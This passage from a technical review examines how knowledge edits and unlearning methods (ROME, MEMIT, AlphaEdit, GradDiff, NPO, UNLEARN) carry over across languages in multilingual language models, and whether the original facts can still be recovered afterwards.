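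Better evidence for separate learning comes from a study that doesn't use editing. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed chosen facts from Persian text, then trained an English model further on that text. If the model could still answer questions about those facts in Persian, it must have transferred them from English or worked out the answers from shallow cues. The researchers tried to limit the use of such cues by including wrong options that were hard to rule out. Only a small fraction of the model's English knowledge transferred. Most of it was general knowledge, and facts related to Persian culture transferred much less.

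A bilingual model often has to learn a fact again in its second language. This makes a second copy plausible, but the study doesn't show that relearning creates one. The Persian text might instead teach the model to connect a Persian name to information it already stores.

### Where recall becomes language-specific

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace how three unedited models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, answer questions in different languages. They ran an English prompt, copied the model's internal vector at the last token, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a prompt in another language.

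For example, the English prompt might be "France's capital is", while the Spanish prompt asks for the capital of Germany. With the English vector inserted at certain layers, the model often gave Germany's capital in English and rarely gave France's capital in Spanish. The English vector therefore carried an instruction to name a capital in English, which the model applied to the country in the Spanish prompt.

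In another test, the English prompt asked for France's capital and the Spanish one for its official language. When Fierro and colleagues patched middle-layer vectors from the English prompt into the Spanish one, XGLM and EuroLLM often gave the capital in Spanish. The vectors already specified the relation but not yet the output language. The researchers conclude that these two models encode the relation first, then the language, and then extract the answer. mT5 encodes the relation and the language at about the same time.

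An instruction formed in English can retrieve a fact about a country named in Spanish, which is strong evidence against completely separate systems but doesn't prove that there is only one copy of the fact. Early layers could hold "Germany" and "Alemania" as separate entries and write Berlin into the same internal format for both. The experiment also included only facts that the model answered correctly, so it provides little evidence about cases where recall fails.

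Two studies looked at those failures using the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into a next-word prediction, skipping the remaining layers. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The English word "Ottawa" appeared in the middle layers, but the final answer was the Chinese name for Toronto. On average across the wrong answers in all the languages tested, the correct answer moved up the rankings in the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it near the end.

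They then replaced the last layers with a simple linear map for each language, fitted on questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama 2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM-560M. Each map served all types of fact, so it is unlikely to have supplied the missing answers. But the maps removed only about 15% of the errors, so most failures had some other cause or needed a better repair.

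Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that many failures occur before the model converts an English answer into the language of the question. In 21.7% of Llama 3.2 3B's errors across the languages they tested, the model reached the correct answer internally in English but failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never ranked first internally, either in English or in the language of the question.

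This could mean that the model couldn't retrieve the fact when prompted in that language, or that it didn't contain the fact at all. To find out, the team added two vectors to the model's internal activity. One made it more likely to translate its internal answer, and the other made it more likely to recall facts as it does when the prompt includes worked examples. They averaged both vectors over many languages and types of fact, so neither could contain the answer to a particular question. Together, the vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 in the weakest language.

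Many of the missing answers were therefore already in the model. Some of the gain could come from better guessing, because a few of the ten relations, such as a country's religion, have few likely answers. The study also covers only one small model and five languages besides English. Still, it shows that a model can fail to answer in one language even when it holds the fact in a form usable in that language.

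Asking questions in more languages is less informative. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that searching for an answer across several languages improved results for every model tested. That would happen whether the languages shared one store of facts that was easier to reach from some of them, or each language had its own copies of different facts.

These studies traced facts the models learned in their original training, so they don't show directly what happens to an edit, but they do show several places where an edit could fail. ROME changes a single layer, often one that comes before the model converts its answer into the output language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, later MLPs also help extract the answer, and Fierro and colleagues suggest that editing methods should target those layers too.

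### An edit can work away from the stored fact

Using edits to measure shared storage assumes that an edit changes the weights that hold the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in English, using 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test behind ROME, to estimate which layers carried the information. They then checked whether ROME worked better at those layers.

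The tracing results did little to predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

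When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to explain. But the result also held for rewordings, for a second model, for fine-tuning edits, and for attempts to make the true answer less likely instead of promoting a false one. Across these versions of the task, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation, so knowing which layers carried a fact was little help in choosing where to suppress it.

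Hase and colleagues hypothesize that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so a strong signal written at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may also be poor at finding stored facts. In either case, a successful edit doesn't establish that the editing method found and replaced the original stored fact.

A transfer could therefore fail even when the languages share a fact, because an English edit could override the fact for questions in English but not for questions in Hindi. Verma and colleagues' α is a reason to expect this, since almost none of an English edit carries over when the subject's name is in Hindi. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several ways to change a model's output in one language, and that these changes may carry over to other languages differently.

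### Why success tells us more than failure

If each language had a completely separate copy of a fact, an English edit would be unlikely to produce the same false answer in Chinese. But even if the languages share a copy, an edit can easily miss it and fail to transfer. Successful transfer is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared copy than failed transfer is of separate copies.

One successful transfer can be much stronger evidence than one failure. As an invented example, suppose that an English edit appears in Chinese 1% of the time if the languages have separate copies of a fact, and 20% of the time if they share a store that most edits miss. If we start out thinking both are equally likely, one success raises the probability of a shared store to about 95%. One failure raises the probability of separate copies only to about 55%, because failure is likely in both cases (99% with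 separate copies and 80% with a shared store).

Repeated failures with the same method add little evidence beyond the first. If ROME's changes rarely reach Hindi because of how it computes them, a thousand failed ROME edits mostly repeat one piece of evidence. A failure with a very different method, such as fine-tuning, adds more, but fine-tuning can also teach the model a narrow English response without changing a shared fact.

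Even successful transfer may show only that languages share part of the path from question to answer. An edit might reach French because "Eiffel" and "Rome" are spelled the same in both languages, even if each language has its own copy of the original fact. A very broad edit might also make "Rome" the answer to many unrelated questions. Transfer between languages with different scripts is stronger evidence of a shared fact, provided that unrelated answers stay the same. Ifergan and colleagues found that 28% of BLOOM's Italian edits carried over to Hindi, where the names and answers usually look completely different. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument, inferring a shared store from forgetting that partly spreads between languages.

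A failed transfer would be better evidence of separate copies if the edit had first worked throughout its own language, including in reworded and reversed sentences and in questions that need an extra reasoning step. The edits discussed so far rarely meet that standard. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' tests, English edits made with ROME almost never carried over to English questions that needed the extra step, so many of the edits may not have changed the underlying fact even in English.

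## Is the old fact still in the model after an edit?

After a locate-and-edit change, the old fact is usually still in the model. In English tests, researchers working only from the edited weights have restored the original output for 55% to 95% of single edits, depending on the model and the method. Cross-lingual scores are weaker evidence because most measure only whether the new answer appears.

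### What cross-lingual scores can show

Bi-ZsRE, MLaKE and CLM-Bench all score edited facts by whether the model gives the new answer. An edited model would score zero in Chinese if it still answered "Paris", but also if it answered "London" or gibberish, so a zero doesn't show that it still gives the old answer.

Efficacy reflects the old answer as well as the new one, because it compares their probabilities. Subtracting an efficacy score from 100 gives the percentage of cases in which the old answer is still at least as probable as the new one. The table gives this percentage for the English CounterFact edits that Verma and colleagues made to Llama-3.1-8B.

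| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.01 | 10.39 | 41.26 | 45.92 | 42.14 |
| ROME | 49.22 | 27.38 | 50.39 | 53.30 | 66.41 |
| MEMIT | 94.85 | 86.98 | 92.91 | 91.35 | 99.13 |

With AlphaEdit, whose results are again the clearest, the old answer scores at least as high as the new one in about 40% of cases in Hindi and Chinese and 10% in German. But the German share depends heavily on the test facts. On ZsRE it is 41%, and even the English share is 24%.

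These shares don't measure how often the model gives the old answer, since a third answer may be more probable than both. The old answer could also remain almost as probable as the new one, for example if the model gave Rome a probability of 35% and Paris 34%.

As the margins showed, AlphaEdit's English edits hardly changed the average ratio of new-answer to old-answer probability in Hindi and Chinese. So in most of the four cases in ten, the old answer was probably already ahead before the edit, and the edit changed little. In many of the other six, the new, false answer was probably already ahead, which suggests that the model had never clearly learned those facts in Hindi or Chinese. Only the unedited model's scores would settle this, because an average can hide large shifts in opposite directions.

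A large shift can also mislead. On Gemma-3-4B, AlphaEdit edits made in Urdu raised the logarithm of the same ratio by 1.9 in Urdu and by 12.8 in English. The edits are unlikely to have taught the model the new fact so much more strongly in English than in Urdu. They probably disrupted its English more broadly, which can make a model stop preferring "Paris" without losing the fact.

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) gives a few worked examples that include a baseline. In one, an English edit to BLOOM-3b changed Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft. The table shows Apple's share of the score when Apple and Microsoft are the only candidates.

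| Test language | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Vietnamese | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Hungarian | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Greek | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In Greek, the model scored Apple clearly higher than the new answer both before and after the edit, so here the failure to transfer is also evidence that the old answer survived. The results were nearly the same in Hungarian, which uses the same alphabet as English. Even in English, where the edit succeeded, Apple kept more than a third of the score. However, a handful of examples is too few to estimate how often old answers survive, and these scores compare only two answers.

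### Does the old answer return in the editing language?

An edited model rarely favors the old answer over the new one when tested with the prompt used for the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) looks for hidden facts by pruning edited models (switching off some of their weights). Before pruning, the old answer was ahead of the new one in at most 1.7% of cases after ROME and MEMIT edits to three models, except for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where the figure was 7.2%. These edits would look nearly perfect on a standard English test.

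In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but returns to the old one in some contexts. They placed one of three kinds of text before the editing prompt: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that mentions it. The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama 3 8B Instruct then gave the old answer on facts from CounterFact. Without the added text, every one of these edits made the new answer more probable than the old one.

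| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the team kept only facts for which the added text had brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The team did not use AlphaEdit to select facts, but the old answer still came back after AlphaEdit edits in up to 73% of cases, so a fact that returns after one method often returns after another.

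A more serious problem for judging what the weights contain is that all three kinds of text name the old answer, so the model could be copying it. Someone could check this by repeating "Madrid" where the test repeats "Paris". If the edited model then placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, the original result would be weak evidence that the weights still contain the old fact.

Xie and colleagues' measurements inside the model don't rule out copying. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject, the old answer consistently ranked below the new one, so the model didn't seem to be rebuilding the old fact there. The old answer came in later, through certain attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer). In ROME-edited Llama, switching off the most active of these heads cut the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

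The team also found directions in these heads' weights that decode to the old answer, and concluded that they encode the original knowledge. But attention moves information between tokens, and a head that copied "Paris" from the added text would also produce an output that decodes to "Paris". These measurements can't show whether the heads are copying the answer or retrieving a fact that the edit left in place.

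Questions that never mention the old answer avoid this problem. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J after ROME edits with questions that need a further step, such as which country the tower is in. Edited models that retained more of the old facts, by the study's own score, gave the original answer to these questions more often and the correct new answer less often.

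That fits the idea that the model still reasons from Paris. But a model may also have learned directly that the tower is in France, in which case it could answer "France" without using the city.

An edited model can give both the old answer and the new one. *CoME* (2025), which combines editing with unlearning of the outdated fact, describes a PMET edit that changed the language of the newspaper *El Correo* from Spanish to English. The edited model wrote "English" and then "Spanish". When *CoME* also removed the old fact, the model gave only the new answer. This single example does not show how often both answers appear.

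### Using edits to delete

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran an early direct test of editing as a way to delete facts. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, and included only facts the model had answered correctly beforehand. In the main version, the edit trained the model to output the word "dummy" in place of the answer.

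A fact counted as recovered if the old answer appeared among 20 candidates. This is a strict standard for deletion, but a reasonable one for private data. Someone guessing a password may have several tries, and a person who wants an address deleted may object to seeing it even in a short list.

One kind of test used the logit lens to extract candidate answers from the model's middle layers. The other sampled answers to reworded questions, which required no access to the weights. The table shows how often each kind recovered the old answer after ROME edits on CounterFact. The middle column gives the better result from two middle-layer tests.

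| Aim of the edit | From middle layers | From rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Output "dummy" | 38% | 29% |
| Make the old answer less likely | 25% | 23% |
| Output a false answer | 99.8% | 20% |
| Make the middle layers' predictions as uncertain as possible | 2% | 28% |

The third row is closest to an ordinary knowledge edit, and there the old answer was almost always among the candidates. That result may not be typical, since the old answer was among the candidates in 45% of cases when the same kind of edit was tested on ZsRE. The old answer was generally recoverable more often after MEMIT edits than after ROME edits. When MEMIT was used to make the model output "dummy" on ZsRE, the old answer was recoverable in 89% of cases.

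Some of these recoveries are probably luck, since twenty guesses at a person's native language would often include the right one even if the model had never stored the fact. Luck is a much poorer explanation for the result with a single candidate, which was still the old answer 18% of the time when it came from the middle layers.

The last row matters most for judging a deletion. Training aimed at the middle layers cut recovery there to 2%, but rewordings still recovered the answer in 28% of cases. A deletion that passes a demanding internal test can therefore still fail when the question is simply reworded. Patil and colleagues also included reworded questions in the edit, which worked against those exact wordings but not against new ones. Stronger edits did reduce recovery through rewordings, but they cut accuracy on closely related facts by about 28 percentage points.

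### Undoing an edit from the weights

Locate-and-edit methods add a change ΔW to a weight matrix, which suggests why so much survives. Subtracting ΔW from the edited matrix W′ would recover the original weights exactly. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo edits without knowing ΔW, the original weights or which fact had changed.

They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

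W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and σ is the piece's size. A ROME edit has the same form, so a strong edit should dominate the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several large pieces.

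The team removed the largest pieces and kept the rest. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched that of the unedited model. These are the best results for single edits:

| Method | Model | Pieces removed | Edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9% |
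| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.9% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

Choosing the best number of pieces after seeing the results makes the method look slightly more effective than it is. For ROME the effect is small, since removing anywhere from 12 to 15 pieces gives almost the same result. Bulk edits were also partly reversible. After 1,000 edits at once, the best reversal rates ranged from 47% to 67% for MEMIT, and were 81% and 63% for AlphaEdit.

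Reversing an edit gives the strongest evidence that an edited model keeps the old fact. In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place the Greek army's headquarters in Glasgow, and the model answered "Athens" again after the reversal. The reversal procedure contains no information about Greece or its army, so the answer must have come from the model itself. Unlike tests that add text to the prompt, this one can't succeed by copying the answer from that text.

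The percentages include every match with the unedited model's next token, even when that model's output didn't contain the fact. For a question about where a television show was released, GPT-2 XL originally continued with "DVD in the US", and the reversal restored those words. Matches on common words such as "the" will also have raised the score. The share of true facts recovered could therefore be lower than the percentages in the table.

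With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, however, much of what produced the original output probably lay outside the edited matrices. Each of these matrices has at most 4,096 pieces, so the best setting removed more than half of them, starting with the largest, in every edited layer. The original output still came back in 64% of cases. Hase and colleagues similarly found that an edit can succeed at layers where there is little sign of the fact.

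Edits can leave traces of the new answer too. Youssef and colleagues trained models to recover the new answer from a matrix edited with ROME. These models were 91% to 99% accurate on kinds of fact seen in training, but the same approach almost never worked for AlphaEdit. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) identified edited subjects by comparing the weights before and after an edit. They then got the old answer by querying the original model, so their result doesn't show that the edited model still contains it.

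Some evidence suggests that an edit does more than hide the old fact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that later training weakened edits, but the original answer seldom came back. The models usually produced a related word instead. If the edits had only hidden an intact fact, further training might have brought the original answer back.

In the study's example, a ROME edit gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After the model was trained on unrelated text for one and a half passes, "Apple" was no longer among the three likeliest words. But the unedited model had given the original answer, "Microsoft", a probability of only 26%, so it held that fact weakly even before the edit. Further training also changes the weights that produced the old answer, and it may have damaged the fact or the model's ability to retrieve it. Still, the result shows that an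 old fact can remain hard to retrieve after the edit has faded.

### What a question in another language adds

The tests of middle layers and weight matrices need full access to the model, and the tests for superficial editing put the old answer in the prompt. A question in another language can be asked without full access and without including the old answer. If a model edited in English still outputs "Paris" when asked in Chinese where the Eiffel Tower stands, it can't have copied the name from the question.

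A question in another language works like a rewording that differs much more from the editing prompt than any English paraphrase does. It may therefore recover a supposedly deleted fact even when the deletion passes internal tests, as rewordings did for Patil and colleagues.

The test misses any fact that the model never knew in the other language. A better test would be to ask the unedited model each question in Chinese, keep the questions it answers correctly, and then count old, new and other answers after the English edit. A few of the old answers would still be lucky guesses.

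If an edited model still gives the old answer in Chinese, we can't tell from that whether the edit erased the fact in English, because the model may store a separate copy for each language. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the fact is gone, since the model still contains it either way.

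## Do experiments that delete facts show the same failures across languages?

Deleting a fact in one language often leaves it available in another, as editing does. Deletions generally spread further across languages than edits, but they spread least to languages with a different script and to the language in which the model first learned the fact. Some of what looks like forgetting in other languages is damage to the model.

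Four papers from 2026 test this directly. Two report the same experiments, so there are three independent studies. All three mainly use invented facts, which the researchers taught the model shortly before trying to remove them.

### How the TOFU test works

The three studies build on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a test set with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also train a retain-only model, which never sees the authors to be forgotten, to measure how well a model can do by guessing. For example, a model could guess from the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti that this invented author was born in Kuwait City.

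For each question, the test compares the right answer with several wrong ones:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the right answer

The ratio uses probabilities adjusted for length and a reworded version of the right answer, so that the model gets no credit for memorising a sentence. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.4, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A model that never learned the fact should usually have a higher ratio.

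The forget-quality score then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retain-only model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any given value, one can work out the share of each model's ratios that fall below it. The test finds the value at which these two shares differ most. If that largest gap is D and there are n questions, a small p-value is roughly

p ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The 2026 studies that use the test count a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. This threshold is a convention, and *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) uses 0.05, as Hossain and Kagal did.

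Suppose 50% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.6, compared with 40% of the retain-only model's, and the gap is no larger at any other ratio. With 20 authors (400 questions), this gap gives a p-value of about 0.04 and the model fails, but with two authors (40 questions), the p-value is about 0.99 and the model passes. The largest gap that can pass is about 9 percentage points with 400 questions and 27 points with 40.

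*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* concludes that forgetting gets harder with more facts. With the NPO method, the p-value was 0.79 when Llama 3 had to forget two authors and 0.03 when it had to forget 20. But by the test's formula, the gap was about 15 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so much of the change in the p-value comes from the number of questions.

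A model can also fail the test because it is broken. Plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the facts to be forgotten, reduced Llama 3's score for general usefulness to zero and gave a p-value of about 10⁻²². The low p-value is evidence that the damaged model behaves differently from one that never learned the facts, but not that it still remembers them. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared original and reworded answers and found that the choice of reference answers also matters.

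### Facts taught in ten languages

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into nine other languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B on the facts in all ten. They then made the model forget the facts about two authors in one language at a time and measured the probability of the right answers in every language.

They compared three methods. GradDiff makes the model worse on the facts to be forgotten while training it to stay accurate on the rest. A variant, GradDiff-KL, also penalises changes to the model's other output. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers, and makes smaller changes as those answers become less likely.

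The table shows the average probability of the right answers, adjusted for length, after unlearning in English. The "never taught" column is for the retain-only model.

| Test language | Before | Never taught | After GradDiff | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
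| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly confined to the language of unlearning. That conclusion fits NPO well, since it moved the model only a third of the way to the retain-only score in French and had almost no effect in Hindi.

GradDiff's effect was much broader. In French, it took the model 84% of the way to the retain-only score. Across the nine languages other than English, the average was about half, with a low of 18% in Hindi. These scores cover the whole reference sentence, so they can also fall when the model words its answer differently.

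GradDiff's result in English is less complete than it looks. The probability of the right answers fell to zero, below the 0.09 of the retain-only model, which never learned them. But the average truth ratio rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, while the retain-only model's was 0.67. GradDiff seems to have made both right and wrong answers less probable, and the model still favoured the right ones almost as much as before. Someone who gave it a list of possible answers might still learn which was correct.

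Similar grammar predicted transfer only weakly, though better than similar sounds did. The correlations with grammatical distance were 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar accounts for at most 16% of the variation in transfer between pairs of languages.

Farashah and colleagues also tested stereotypes about nationalities, which the model had learned in its original training. They trained it in English to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that invited a stereotype, and stereotyped answers became less common in all ten languages. This might mean that knowledge from the original training is easier to remove in every language, or only that the model learned to choose "Unknown" more often. The team found that it tended to do so even on unrelated questions unless they added a penalty against this.

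### The same results in two papers

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. It compared seven unlearning methods on Aya 23 and on models from the Llama and Mistral families. The task was to forget 20 authors.

Later in the year, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used these results in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* to argue that forgetting in one language is not enough to protect private data. They also wrote the earlier study and say that their results come from it. The p-values for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 are the same in both papers, so the second is not a replication. It adds a check of the translations, in which bilingual reviewers accepted 93% to 99% of 400 examples per version.

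Most of the seven methods failed even when both the unlearning and the test were in English. Only UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck developed, passed in another language on the multilingual models. It trains small matrices, one layer at a time, to capture the weight changes associated with the facts. It then removes the part that overlaps with related material the model should keep, and subtracts a mixture of the original and reduced matrices from the model's weights.

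The table shows UNLEARN's results on Llama 3. "Utility kept" is the model's general score in the test language as a share of its score before unlearning.

| Test language | p after unlearning in English | Utility kept | p after unlearning in Hindi | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 97% | 0.002 | 69% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 86% | 0.00004 | 64% |
| Italian | 0.249 | 85% | 0.0000009 | 65% |
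| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 78% | 0.090 | 83% |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 69% | 0.154 | 94% |

By the 0.1 threshold, forgetting spreads from English to Spanish and Italian but not to Hindi, and it doesn't spread from Hindi to any other version. The results look less clear-cut when the p-values are converted back into gaps. Before unlearning, the largest gap from the retain-only model was about 27 points in Spanish and 31 in Hindi. Unlearning in English reduced these gaps to 8 and 10 points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points, so English unlearning closed most of the Hindi gap too, even though the Hindi result failed the test. Unlearning in Hindi left larger gaps, about 13 points in English and 19 in Italian.

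However, a smaller gap isn't always due to forgetting. A damaged model can lose its preference for right answers over wrong ones, which makes it look more like a model that never learned the facts. Unlearning in English lowered the model's general score in Hindi by nearly a third. Unlearning in Hindi lowered its general score in English by about as much, but did much less harm in Hindi.

With another method, FLAT, forgetting more clearly failed to spread between languages. On Llama 3, unlearning in English nearly passed the test in English (p = 0.084). In Spanish the p-value was about 10⁻¹², and the gap was almost as large as before unlearning. The model kept 71% of its Spanish utility, so it probably retained most of the facts in Spanish.

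The exact figures may not be reliable. UNLEARN's score on Mixtral, with both unlearning and testing in English, is 0.334 in some of the study's tables and 0.215 in another. The study's description of the score as a comparison between the unlearned model and the original also can't be right, because an unchanged model would then score perfectly, whereas the unaltered models score close to zero.

Unlearning in several languages together often helped. Unlearning the facts in every version except Hindi gave Aya 23 a p-value of 0.201 in Hindi, compared with 0.040 after unlearning in English alone. The study reports that this always works better than unlearning in a single other language, but its table shows an exception in Spanish, where the combined method scored 0.165 on Aya 23 and unlearning in English alone scored 0.248.

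### Facts taught in one language

A private fact may appear in a model's training data in only one language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, recreated this case by teaching Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts from TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. They then trained the models to say "I don't know" when asked about two of those authors. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

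Few of the facts transferred to other languages before unlearning. When the team taught Qwen in English, it scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. A low score in one of those languages after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked.

A more informative test is to teach the model a fact in one language, unlearn it in another, and then ask about it in the first. The table shows how much unlearning this way changed Qwen's score.

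| Taught and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning a fact nearly always worked in the language it was taught in, and usually had little effect in any other language. The main exception was unlearning in English, which cut scores by over half for facts taught in Turkish and by nearly half for those taught in German. It had much less effect on facts taught in Russian and none on those taught in Chinese.

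Before unlearning, Qwen could answer only 11% of English questions about facts taught in Turkish. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44, so unlearning in one language can affect a fact that the model rarely states in that language. One reason may be that the model can retrieve the fact but can't express it in that language. When the team taught Qwen facts in English and asked about them in German, telling it to answer in English raised its score by 61 points.

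An earlier study, *Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2024), also varied the language of teaching. Lu and Koehn added a false detail to each of 100 news stories. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on true articles in English and false ones in a single language, which was different for each copy. They used a method like GradDiff to remove the false details, and stopped if the quality of answers about the true stories fell by more than 20%.

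When the false stories were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the stories were in another language, it removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those to questions in the stories' language, and further training didn't help. Someone who tested only in English would have thought the false details were almost gone.

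Unlearning in the language of the false stories, by contrast, removed 97% of false answers in that language and 84% in languages with little training data, such as Urdu and Hausa. But false answers rose by 11% in English and changed little in languages with plenty of data, such as German and Chinese. Only unlearning in both English and the original language removed nearly all the false answers in every language.

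Lu and Koehn explain this pattern by the language in which the model answered. When asked about a false detail in a language with plenty of data, the model used English in 62% of its answers. In languages with little data, it often used the language of the false stories. Some of the apparent transfer from English to German may therefore come from German questions that the model answered in English.

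They also tried unlearning in 20 other languages at once, none of which were used for the nine-language set of false stories. This increased false answers by 30% in English and by 117% in the tested languages with little data. They suggest that unlearning pushes information from some languages into others, but they don't show this happening inside the model. A simpler possibility is that the training changed which language the model answers in.

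### Why the results differ

The disagreement is probably mostly due to which languages the facts were taught in. If a model learned a fact only in English, its answers in other languages depend on the English training, so removing the fact in English can affect them all. Farashah and colleagues taught every fact in ten languages, so the training in each language had to be undone. The best support for this explanation comes from Lu and Koehn, who used the same model and method throughout and found that unlearning in English worked in every language for false stories taught in English, but not for those taught in other languages.

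The method also matters. With the same model and the same facts, GradDiff achieved 84% of the full change in French, while NPO achieved 33%. NPO also removed less in English, but it still achieved 82% of the full change there, so this explains only part of the difference. Farashah and colleagues describe the pattern as largely independent of method because the results correlate at 0.77 to 0.92. As with editing, such correlations are weak evidence of how far the effect spreads.

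The amount of training data in a language doesn't by itself explain the results. Farashah and colleagues place Indonesian, Hebrew and Hindi in the same class of data availability. Yet unlearning in English with GradDiff produced 77% of the full change in Indonesian, 38% in Hebrew and 18% in Hindi.

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Under a p-value threshold, a gap of 8 points counts as success and one of 10 as failure. An average probability shows partial forgetting, but not whether the model would still output the fact. Scoring the model's answers comes closest to measuring what a user would see, though it can miss facts that the model still favours but no longer outputs. *Knowledge Beyond Language*, by Hwang, Kim and colleagues, proposes scoring several languages together, because separate tests don't show whether the same fact is gone from all of them.

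It is less clear how much these results depend on using invented facts. A model that learned a fact from thousands of documents probably has more ways to recall it than one that saw it in a few rounds of fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to facts from a model's original training, and so do Lizzo and Heck. The stereotype experiment is the only one here that deals with material from original training, and it covers general associations rather than single facts.

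### Can the forgotten facts be recovered?

Other researchers have often recovered forgotten material by training the model a little more, a method called relearning. This leaves some doubt about whether the facts were still in the model, because the extra training might have helped supply them. Xiang and colleagues recovered facts without training the unlearned model further.

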